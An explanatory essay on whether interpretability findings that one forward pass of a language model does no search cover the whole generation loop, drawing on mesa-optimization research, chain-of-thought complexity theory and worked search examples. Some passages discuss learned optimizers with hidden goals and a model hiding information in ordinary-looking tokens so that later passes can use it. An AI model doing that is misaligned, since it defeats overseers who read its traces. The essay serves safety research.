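# Search carried out across many forward passes of a language model

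## Forward passes, loops, and the claim that a network does not search

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Search means generating several candidate actions or solutions, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the evaluations. A model might search within a single pass. It might also search over many passes, either by writing candidates out, reading them back and picking among them, or because an outside program makes it do so. Someone who inspects the inside of a network and finds no search may therefore have shown only that it does not search within a single pass.

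### From a text to the next token

Before the network runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers, each with its own learned weights.

A layer has two parts. For each position in the text, the attention part computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the position's vector. This is how the vector for "it" can pick up information about a carrot mentioned six words earlier. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with score z gets a probability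 proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, which the operator sets. At a temperature near zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability, and higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. The program either draws a token from these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one.

The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole network again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, so every answer longer than one token comes from a loop. In practice the software stores the intermediate results for earlier positions instead of recomputing them. This doesn't change the outcome, because earlier positions never depend on later ones. The chosen token is the only new information that enters between one pass and the next.

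Within a forward pass, information moves only upward from layer to layer. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that this puts a hard limit on the number of sequential steps the network can perform before it produces a token.

### Search, planning and amortised policies

Suppose two chess players face the same position. The first sees a knight move at a glance, because years of play have taught them which moves suit positions like this, and could not say what the alternatives were. This player is using an amortised policy, a learned mapping that gives a good choice directly, without comparing candidates when it is used. The second player is searching. They consider the knight move, a rook move and a pawn push, follow each for a few replies, judge the resulting positions, and play the move that led to the best one.

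The word "amortised" comes from accounting. Beren Millidge explains in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) that learning the mapping takes a lot of computation but each later use takes little, so the computation spent on learning is spread over all the uses. Planning means choosing present steps by their expected later consequences, and it is a broader term than search because it doesn't require comparing alternatives. For example, a chess player who follows one forced line to checkmate and then plays its first move has planned without comparing that line to any other.

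Chess engines make the contrast measurable. In Leela Chess Zero, part of a neural network (the policy network) proposes moves, and a tree search explores them. In a tournament that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, the policy network alone was rated 2292, while Leela with 400 simulations of tree search per move was rated 2858. By the usual rating formula, that gap means the stronger side takes about 96% of the points.

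Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own transformer to predict how good a given move is, using evaluations by the chess engine Stockfish as training targets. To choose a move, a program runs this network once for each legal move, of which a position has about 30 on average, and plays the one with the highest prediction. The system reached grandmaster level in fast games against humans, and Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing without explicit search. It doesn't follow any line of play, but comparing all the legal moves and picking the best is a search one move deep. Each forward pass evaluates only one move, and the program compares the results.

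Search is therefore a matter of degree. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), an essay on an AI safety forum, treats a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. A pathfinding algorithm that scores millions of candidates is at one end of the scale, and a thermostat is at the other. A commenter objected that listing and scoring options is only the brute-force kind of search. On this view, a search is anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, and skilled humans do this mostly by working on subproblems and analogies. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects how someone would inspect a network for search. Counting candidates gives them something definite to look for, but may miss a clever search that handles few complete candidates.

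### Why anyone would want to certify the absence of search

Interest in internal search comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Under this definition, a system's behaviour is not enough to show whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because a human searched for a design that would do so, but the cap itself runs no search.

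Training selects a network because it performs well on the training examples. If that network searches, it ranks candidates by a criterion that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues worry that this criterion may match the intended goal in training but differ from it elsewhere. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might navigate competently to the wrong place.

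An amortised policy can also go wrong in new situations, but Millidge expects its errors to be milder. Its behaviour there depends on how well the learned mapping generalises, and is likely to stay close to its earlier behaviour. A system that searches afresh can depart from its earlier behaviour without limit, given enough computing power.

In arguments of this kind, internal search distinguishes an agent from a tool. A passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Google Maps as the model of a tool. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the user decides what to do. But finding a good route among many is itself a search, so the distinction is not sharp. The route finder differs from an agent in that its designers chose what it looks for and it does not act on the result.

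A system may also be an agent without searching. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes processes that try out many options from controllers, such as a heat-seeking missile, that use feedback to steer along a single path. Demski suspects that controllers become agent-like at some point before they contain a search. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. Proof that a network does not search would therefore remove one important reason to fear it as an agent, but other reasons would remain.

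### What a per-pass certificate asserts

A per-pass certificate is a finding, from inspecting a network's internals, that no single forward pass carries out search. It applies to a network with fixed weights and a specified class of input texts. The finding is that, for every text in the class, the computation of next-token probabilities has no stage at which the network represents several candidates, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to choose between them.

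Every pass ends with a score for each token in the vocabulary, but this does not make it fail the test, because the scores are the direct output of a mapping. To search, the network would have to hold a candidate and evaluate it before producing its output. The certificate is compatible with an amortised policy of any strength and with planning along a single line. It does not cover what a sequence of passes does.

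The claim that a network does not search is also hard to establish. NicholasKees and janus observe that looking for candidates in one format and finding none rules out only that format. For example, a chess network might search over threats to its king without ever representing a complete line of play.

### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A claim that a network does not search needs evidence, because researchers have found look-ahead inside single forward passes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network with the tree search switched off. They used about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network does not. For each puzzle, they also ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the internal vector for one square from that run into the original run. The square where the player's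 follow-up move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Overwriting its vector in a middle layer reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other, which is evidence of more than one candidate in a single pass but does not show how the network weighs them. Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*,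 found thousands of puzzles in which middle layers had the solution and late layers replaced it, usually with a quieter move.

The usual test for language models is a rhyming couplet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a first line ending in "grab it", represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it begins the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green".

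The evidence from open models is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Internal features for a coming word such as "accountant" led the largest of them to write "an" rather than "a", but in couplets even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three model families and found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information stored at the line break, while the others kept drawing on the rhyme word itself. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models, so whether a model appears to plan depends partly on the test.

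### Reasoning traces, scaffolds and a number game

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before its answer. Each token of the trace comes from an ordinary forward pass and becomes input to all later passes. Current models often generate traces of thousands of tokens on hard problems. A trace can contain an attempted solution, a statement that it fails, and a return to an earlier point to try something else.

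A scaffold is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly and determines how its outputs are used. One of the simplest, a generate-and-test loop, samples 20 solutions to a programming problem, runs each against a set of tests, and returns one that passes. More elaborate scaffolds keep a record of partial solutions and select which to extend, or give the model an error message and prompt it for another attempt. Leela's tree search is a scaffold in the same sense, because program code runs the search and the network evaluates one position at a time.

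Much of the research on search in language models uses a number game called Countdown, after a British television show. The player gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number at most once. Some versions require the player to use every number. The Game of 24 is one such version, with four numbers and a target of 24.

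A player trying to make 24 from 3, 6, 7 and 10 might reasonably start by adding 10 and 7. That leaves 17, 3 and 6, which cannot be combined to make 24, so the player has to go back and start differently. Dividing 6 by 3 gives 2, multiplying that by 7 gives 14, and adding 10 gives 24.

The space of possibilities is small. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations, counting subtraction and division once in each order. That makes 36 first steps. The three remaining numbers allow 18 second steps, and the last two allow six more, for at most 3,888 sequences. A computer can try them all in an instant, and anyone can check a proposed answer by doing the arithmetic.

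## The argument that a finding about one pass does not cover the loop

A per-pass certificate describes one run of the network, but a user's answer comes from many runs in sequence. The argument that the certificate does not cover the whole sequence has four steps.

1. The certificate is about a function, f, which takes a text and returns next-token probabilities. It states that computing f involves no search.
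2. What an operator deploys is a loop around f. The first pass computes f(x₀), where x₀ is the prompt, the second computes f(x₁), where x₁ is the prompt plus one token, and so on. From the second pass onward, the input to f includes the system's own earlier outputs, and a scaffold may add text of its own.
3. Iterating a function can produce a search even if the function itself does not search.
4. So "f does not search" does not imply "the deployed system does not search". Anyone who wants the second claim needs a further premise about the loop.

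The first two steps describe how the systems work, and the last follows from the others. Only step 3 needs a proof, and a single example is enough.

### A lookup table that can run any search

The example comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed set of states. For every combination of state and symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the state to enter next. Each step is one lookup in this table.

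Some of these machines are universal, which means they can carry out any program written on the tape, along with its input, in the right code. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) uses a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, so the machine's table has only 30 entries. Under a typical entry, if the machine is in state A with a 1 under the head, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A.

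No entry in the table lists options or scores them, so no single step searches. Yet repeated lookups carry out a tree search when the tape holds a chess engine, and sort a list when it holds a sorting program. The table has the same 30 entries in both cases, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by inspecting it, which proves step 3.

The proof carries over to functions that produce text. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), each token records the new state, the symbol written and the head's movement for one step of a Turing machine. The next-token function works out from the record so far where the head is and which symbol is there, then looks up the next step without comparing alternatives. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) shows that even simpler functions, linear predictors, can compute anything a Turing machine can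 when run in a loop.

Schuurmans and colleagues obtained the result for an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, without changing its weights. They translated the universal machine into 2,027 rules that act on a queue of symbols. Each rule matches the two symbols at the front, adds one or two symbols at the back, and removes the front symbol. They put all the rules into one prompt and tested the model on every case at temperature zero, and it gave the right output each time. Because every step of every program reduces to one of these cases, the model in its loop can run any program.

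Unlike an ordinary chat, this loop uses software that gives the model two symbols at a time, along with the rules, and puts the output at the end of the queue. The construction shows what a loop can do in principle, but it is far too slow to be practical for playing chess. Moving the head one cell to the right on a string of n symbols takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, which is almost a million when n is 100.

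### A search in twenty lines

In a small example of the number game, the player must make 21 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The player can only add, multiply, or subtract the smaller number from the larger. There are nine possible first steps, which the player tries in this order: 2 + 3, 2 × 3, 3 − 2, 2 + 5, 2 × 5, 5 − 2, 3 + 5, 3 × 5, 5 − 3. Each step leaves two numbers, which the player can combine in three ways, so there are 27 complete sequences, only one of which makes 21.

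Six rules are enough to find it. Each rule produces the next line of text from the last line and, at most, the problem statement and the most recent first step.

- Rule A: after the problem statement, write the first step at the head of the list.
- Rule B: after a first step, add the two numbers it leaves.
- Rule C: after a sum or product of those two numbers that misses the target, apply the next operation to the same two numbers.
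- Rule D: after a difference that misses the target, write "back".
- Rule E: after "back", write the first step that comes next on the list, or "no solution" if the list has run out.
- Rule F: after a result that equals the target, write "solved".

| Line | Text | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers 2, 3, 5; target 21 | (given) |
| 2 | 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5 | A |
| 3 | 5 + 5 = 10 | B |
| 4 | 5 × 5 = 25 | C |
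| 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | C |
| 6 | back | D |
| 7 | 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 6 and 5 | E |
| 8 | 6 + 5 = 11 | B |
| 9 | 6 × 5 = 30 | C |
| 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 | C |
| 11 | back | D |
| 12 | 3 − 2 = 1, leaving 1 and 5 | E |
| 13 | 1 + 5 = 6 | B |
| 14 | 1 × 5 = 5 | C |
| 15 | 5 − 1 = 4 | C |
| 16 | back | D |
| 17 | 2 + 5 = 7, leaving 7 and 3 | E |
| 18 | 7 + 3 = 10 | B |
| 19 | 7 × 3 = 21 | C |
| 20 | solved | F |

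A different person could write each line. The person writing line 5 would see that 25 is not 21 and that subtraction comes after multiplication, and would write the subtraction. None of them would weigh one option against another or need to know that a search is under way, but together they would generate eleven candidates, evaluate each one and settle on the one that works. This is a depth-first search, which follows each first step to its end before trying the next.

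Backtracking is also spread over several lines. The word "back" in line 6 amounts to a return to an earlier state only because rule E then goes back to the original three numbers. If someone replaces line 12 with "3 × 5 = 15, leaving 15 and 2", the later lines follow the same rules, reach the end of the list and finish with "no solution". The search misses the answer because the record of its progress is in the text.

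This search stops at its first success. A search for the best result would also have to keep the best one so far on the page and compare each new result with it. With more rules, it could make that comparison one digit at a time over many lines, as a Turing machine would.

A real transformer can do the same kind of work on a harder problem. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) designed one for 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₄ is false". The transformer writes down an assumption and then what follows from it. If it reaches a contradiction, it writes a backtracking token and tries a different assumption.

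In each pass, the network gathers the current partial assignment from the text, checks it against all the conditions at once, and uses a prioritised list of cases to choose the next token. If the assignment meets every condition, the network outputs "SAT". If there is a contradiction and an assumption to undo, it backtracks. Each pass handles only one partial assignment, so the alternatives appear only at different points in the sequence.

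The network has seven layers, and Pan and colleagues compiled its weights from program code. They tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 formulas, with 4 to 20 variables, and it decided every formula correctly. In the worst case, the design needs p·2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables, but in the tests it never needed more than 8p·2^(0.08p), or about 485 for 20 variables. Networks trained on examples of this procedure were nearly perfect on formulas of the sizes they had trained on, but did much worse on larger ones.

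### When the certificate would carry over

A search over many passes has to produce several candidates, provide information about them to whatever chooses among them, and let an evaluation affect the result. If a system lacks any of these, the finding about one pass does extend to the whole system.

The clearest case is a system with few iterations. A spam filter that outputs a single token, "spam" or "not spam", has no loop, so a certificate for its one pass covers everything it does. A system limited to ten tokens has a loop but little room to search. The number-game search took twenty lines to get through eleven candidates, and each line would take a language model several tokens. A cap on tokens limits how many candidates the system can write down and examine, though it does not rule out search completely.

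It is harder to stop a search by limiting the information that one pass leaves for the next. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 17 bits, and tracking a position among the 27 sequences of the number game takes fewer than five. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* suggests that an optimizer could form across passes by hiding information in ordinary-looking output tokens for later passes to use. Millidge thought such an optimizer would probably not develop easily in ordinary text generation. He also noted that no hiding is necessary if the model has a scratchpad or an external memory, since these are meant to pass information on.

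An operator could completely close the channel between passes by discarding each output and calling the model again with the original prompt, so that the calls could not build on one another. But a generate-and-test loop can consist of such independent calls. Information then goes to the scaffold instead of to later passes, and the scaffold makes the selection. The certificate therefore carries over to the loop only if the channel to the scaffold is closed as well.

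A system can also run for thousands of passes, with all the text available to each, and still not search. For example, a model that translates a long document from start to finish does not search if neither it nor a program rejects one version in favour of another. An operator can enforce a token limit by design, but whether anything makes a selection depends on the particular run, and only the outputs and the surrounding code show whether it happened.

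Current reasoning models meet none of these conditions on hard problems. They run for thousands of passes, and each pass can use all the text so far, which often includes judgments of earlier attempts that affect what the model writes next. Coding agents add a program that runs tests and returns the results. The certificate may not even cover every individual pass, because an inspector who has checked f on ordinary prompts has not necessarily checked it on the texts full of half-finished attempts that the loop soon gives it.

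### A fixed budget for each pass

There is also an argument that training is unlikely to produce search inside a pass. It responds to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which claims that training favours search because search is compact. When a task needs very complex behaviour, a network that stores a goal and a method for finding good actions may be simpler than one that stores the right action for every situation, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

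In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objects that this argument measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores how much computation it takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it is hopelessly slow. Training a network is more like tuning a machine of fixed size than looking for the shortest program. Vendrov's illustrative figures for the machine are at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better direct policy. He expects training to produce a bundle of heuristics, except in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

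*Clarifying mesa-optimization* reaches a similar conclusion. It compares a single pass to a chess grandmaster who has one second per move and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis.

Vendrov soon moderated his view in response to *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), whose main point is that good search rarely means listing complete plans. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store starts from the tightest constraint, perhaps a full calendar, finds a free hour, and only then picks a shop near where they will be. Vendrov replied that this had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A*, a pathfinding algorithm that uses estimates to decide which routes to explore first. He added that problems with a recursive structure would favour such algorithms even more, but only in recurrent networks, which transformers are not.

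There is also experimental work on the other side. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesize that transformers perform well because their architecture favours a learned optimization process within the forward pass. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cited a 12-layer transformer that learned from examples in its prompt about as well as a small network after 5,000 steps of conventional training. Twelve layers are too few to run those 5,000 steps one after another, so the similar performance does not show which algorithm the transformer uses. The author who replied considered the evidence in this area inconclusive.

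Vendrov's argument is about the computation available in one pass, which is fixed, but the total available for an answer grows with the answer's length. With 50 serial steps per pass, an answer of 1,000 tokens can involve a chain of 50,000 steps, and the text serves as extra memory. The system can therefore make room for a search by writing more tokens instead of giving up a good policy. Search also becomes more compact, because the same weights carry out every round over many passes, while a search inside one pass needs separate layers for each round. Generating text is a form of recurrence, so even Vendrov's remark about recurrent networks applies to a transformer that reads its own output.

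Whether training takes advantage of this depends on what it rewards. In the dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu discuss models trained almost entirely to predict the next token. habryka can picture such a model searching over a whole completion but has trouble picturing it searching within one pass, and suggests that feedback on whole completions might produce something more dangerous. Developers of reasoning models now use such feedback, rewarding correct final answers. This training favours written search if it leads to more correct answers.

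The budget argument is still a reason to doubt that a single pass contains an elaborate search, but it is no reason to doubt that the system as a whole will search. If anything, it suggests that search would move into the text when a problem needs more steps than one pass allows. Vendrov's essay mentions Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. Its table has eight entries, and iterating it can carry out any computation. He used it to warn that a simple mechanism can behave unpredictably, which is equally true of a loop around a network.

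### Whether a loop through text is different in kind

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished forum essay, begins by comparing weights to genes. A gene acts many times during an organism's life, so a single mutation can set up a process that repeats. In a transformer, each weight acts at only one layer in a pass, so a search inside the pass would need a similar mechanism at many layers, which the essay considers unlikely to arise from training.

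A commenter asked whether a long chain of thought counts as a looping algorithm of this kind. The author agreed that models run in loops but regarded this as different from running an optimization algorithm inside one pass. The author granted that a model such as Claude can write out several ideas, rank them and pick the best, but said that whether it pursues a goal still depends on its weights, and that it may refuse a goal in the prompt. People who worry about inner optimization fear a system that relentlessly pursues a hidden goal of its own.

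The commenter offered an analogy with the brain. Evolution shaped how a single neuron fires, but the thoughts that arise from many neurons can aim at delicious food regardless of evolutionary fitness. Another participant accepted that one pass cannot do much optimizing but thought this mattered little in practice, since models run for more than one pass. In long chains of thought, models openly consider several courses of action.

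The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone concerned with what the system can achieve, such as finding a plan its operators did not foresee, has no reason to care whether the search happens in the layers or in the text. The location does matter to someone who wants to detect the search or interfere with it. In the number game, changing one line of the text made the search fail, whereas interfering with a search inside the network would require finding it there first.

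The author's point about goals is strongest when the goal is written in the text, as the target of 21 is, and weaker for open-ended tasks. When a model writes three business plans and picks one, the plans are in the text, but the standard for ranking them comes partly from training. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a system that ranks options by a criterion no programmer wrote, and a loop can do this even if each pass evaluates only one option.

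### What the certificate is still good for

A defender of the certificate could welcome all this, because people can read a search that takes place in text or program code, which is better than having it hidden in the weights. In the number game, anyone can see which candidates the search tried and why it dropped them. In a generate-and-test loop, the code also shows how the program makes its choice. But a certificate would cover every text in a class at once, while someone who reads traces learns only about the runs they read, and has to keep reading for as long as the system is in use.

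The text also has to mean what it appears to mean. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes two criteria for treating an intermediate step as readable. Training must have directly pushed the step towards imitating human writing or looking good to people, and must have put only limited pressure on it towards other ends. Training that rewards only correct final answers makes the second criterion harder to meet, because it favours whatever text leads to the right answer, whether or not a person can follow it. Whether current traces describe the process that produces the answer is an empirical question.

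Another defence is that the passes must still contain the ability to propose options and evaluate them, so an inspector could look for those abilities instead. This is reasonable for a specialised system such as the network that Pan and colleagues built, which has identifiable parts that detect a contradiction and trigger backtracking. In a general-purpose model, finding such abilities would be little evidence that it searches, because a model that can write a paragraph and judge one has both, whether or not it ever combines them in a search. Failing to find them would not rule out search either. The universal Turing machine's table contains nothing that proposes or evaluates moves, because the program on the tape does all of that. A prompt can likewise supply a search procedure that the model only has to follow one step at a time.

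The certificate does rule out search in one place where it could plausibly occur, a single forward pass. Selecting the better of two options takes very little machinery. *Inner Optimization Mechanisms in Neural Nets* notes that networks can do it with ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. The larger of two scores a and b is b + ReLU(a − b). Comparing scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, finds the highest of 1,024 in ten rounds. The same post lists writing plans on a scratchpad and comparing them as a separate mechanism, which looking for circuits of this kind would miss.

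An inspector cannot detect a search inside one pass by reading the model's output, because the search can finish before the model writes a token. If the inspector could rule out such a search, any search by a text-generating model would have to leave its intermediate results in the tokens, which an operator can log. The tokens might still hide information, as Millidge warned, but the operator would know where to look for it.

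## What complexity theory proves about one pass and many

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, such as time, memory, or the number of steps that must happen one after another. Its results for transformers place a limit on what one forward pass can compute, so we can rule out some searches within a pass without inspecting the weights. Much of this limit disappears when the network writes intermediate steps. A loop of such passes can provably run any search that an ordinary program can finish in reasonable time.

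### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. It takes bits as input, each gate applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT to the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation takes when there is enough hardware.

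Each circuit handles inputs of one length only. Theorists therefore study families of circuits, one for every input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. The results for transformers use these classes of problems:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Constant depth means that the depth is the same for ten bits as for a million. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A gate may have any number of inputs.
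- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With these, a circuit of constant depth can count, add up a long list of numbers, and multiply or divide.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, each of which may depend on the one before.

AC0 is smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute the majority of their inputs. TC0 lies inside P, but it is not known whether it is smaller than P (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Most theorists believe it is smaller. Otherwise every efficient program, however long its chain of dependent steps, would have an equivalent TC0 circuit of fixed depth.

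### The ceiling on a single pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, whatever the length n of its prompt. If it stores each number with about log n bits, just enough to write down a position in the text, then every problem it can decide in one pass lies in TC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and connects these circuits. The circuits for attention use majority gates because attention averages up to n numbers. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth.

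The limit is lower for a transformer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such a transformer stays inside AC0, even if it rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. It therefore cannot tell whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

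Some problems are probably beyond even TC0. Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times, announcing each move, and the task is to decide whether every cup ends where it began. Following the moves in order takes n dependent steps. Faster parallel methods exist, but none of constant depth is known. Finding one would prove that TC0 equals NC1, a class theorists believe is larger.

The upper bound on what one forward pass can compute still allows some kinds of search. A constant-depth circuit can score a polynomial number of candidates in parallel, compare every pair, and output the one that wins all its comparisons, provided that scoring one candidate also takes only constant depth. The bound probably excludes long searches in which each candidate depends on how the previous one turned out.

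### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering. One of their benchmarks is the class of regular languages, which are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one reading. The game with the cups is an example. The table combines their results with a tighter bound for short traces by Li and colleagues.

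| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because few traces of that length are possible. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 traces, and log n tokens can form only n, where n is the length of the input. A circuit can check all of these traces in parallel, find the one in which each token is what the network would have produced, and read off its answer. The circuit therefore stays at polynomial size and constant depth.

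With n steps, the transformer can write down the arrangement of the cups after each move, so each pass only has to apply one move to the latest arrangement. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an efficient program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine by writing t steps, and that a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's whole run in roughly n² + t² steps.

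Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps r that is at least n, some problems can be solved with r^1.01 steps but not with r. The same holds for any exponent above 1. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, by which Turing machines can solve strictly more problems when they have enough extra time. Translating between traces and Turing machines loses some efficiency, so this theorem alone separates only t steps from t⁹. To separate closer step counts, Le and colleagues pad the inputs with blank symbols. If a small increase in steps ever added no solvable problems, padding would show that the next small increase added none either, and so on up to t⁹ steps, which would contradict the first separation.

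Similar reasoning separates one pass from many without relying on an unproved conjecture. A Turing machine can simulate a single pass of a fixed transformer in roughly n² steps, and some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². A trace of about n³ tokens can therefore solve problems that a single pass cannot. This proof uses only the total amount of work in a pass, not its depth. The problems are also artificial, so the result does not settle whether one pass can solve the game with the cups.

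### How tokens carry a computation

The construction by Li and colleagues uses one token for each gate of a circuit. For example, in a circuit with inputs x₁ and x₂, gate 3 might compute NOT x₁ and gate 4 the AND of x₂ and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the first pass looks up x₁ and writes 1. The next pass looks up x₂ and the token just written, and writes 1, which is the circuit's output. The network uses each token's position to determine which gate to compute and where to find that gate's inputs.

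By writing T steps, a network can simulate any circuit of size T, however deep. Once the network has written a value, that value becomes an ordinary input token, so the next step starts from depth zero even if the value took a thousand gates to compute. This depends on the tokens carrying results. Li and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only a row of dots before its answer and did no better than when it answered directly.

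Their construction allows a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths, and each of their tokens records one step of a Turing machine, as in the earlier proof about lookup tables. The difficult part is finding the symbol under the head, because the text records the machine's steps but not the tape itself. The network has to add up all previous head movements to get the current position, find the last time the head was there, and read off what the machine wrote then.

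Attention computes averages, which makes it awkward to add up the head's moves. Suppose the head has moved right, right, left and right, so that it is two cells from the start. The average movement is 2/4, but it was 2/2 after the first two moves, when the head was on the same cell. The network therefore also computes one divided by the number of moves, which gives the pair (0.5, 0.25) now and (1, 0.5) earlier. These pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network scales them to the same length, an operation transformers already include. Pairs for different cells point in different directions, so attention can pick out the times when the head was on the current cell. An extra term makes it choose the latest.

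*Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent*, by Chen, Ganti and colleagues, shows that a transformer of constant depth can run any number of steps of gradient descent on examples in its prompt if it writes out intermediate steps as tokens. Gradient descent is the standard numerical optimisation method for training neural networks.

These proofs use idealised components. In the Turing-machine construction, for example, attention gives equal weight to the best matches and none to anything else, whereas real attention always gives some weight to the rest. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) obtained the result with ordinary attention and heavy rounding, but the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length in their construction. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise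 enough for contexts up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

The analysis also covers models that periodically replace their trace with a summary and continue from there. The context then only has to hold the information needed to continue, which can be much less than the full trace. A depth-first search, for instance, has to keep its current line and the options still open, but it can discard dead ends. A limited context window therefore does not by itself limit how long a search can run.

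### Finding a route through a graph

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a route leads from one node of a graph to another. Suppose the prompt lists these one-way connections and asks whether there is a route from 1 to 8:

5→2, 1→4, 3→8, 4→7, 1→6, 7→3, 6→4, 2→9, 9→5

A trace can list the reachable nodes one round at a time. Node 1 connects to 4 and 6. The only new node these lead to is 7, which leads to 3, which leads to 8. The full trace is "1; 4, 6; 7; 3; 8", and the answer is yes because it reaches 8. If the question had been about node 9, the next round would have found no new nodes and the answer would have been no.

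To write the next node, a pass finds the first connection in the prompt that starts at a node from the previous round and ends at a node not yet in the trace. It can check all the connections at once, so this takes constant depth for a graph of any size. Each pass looks only one connection ahead, and together the passes carry out a breadth-first search.

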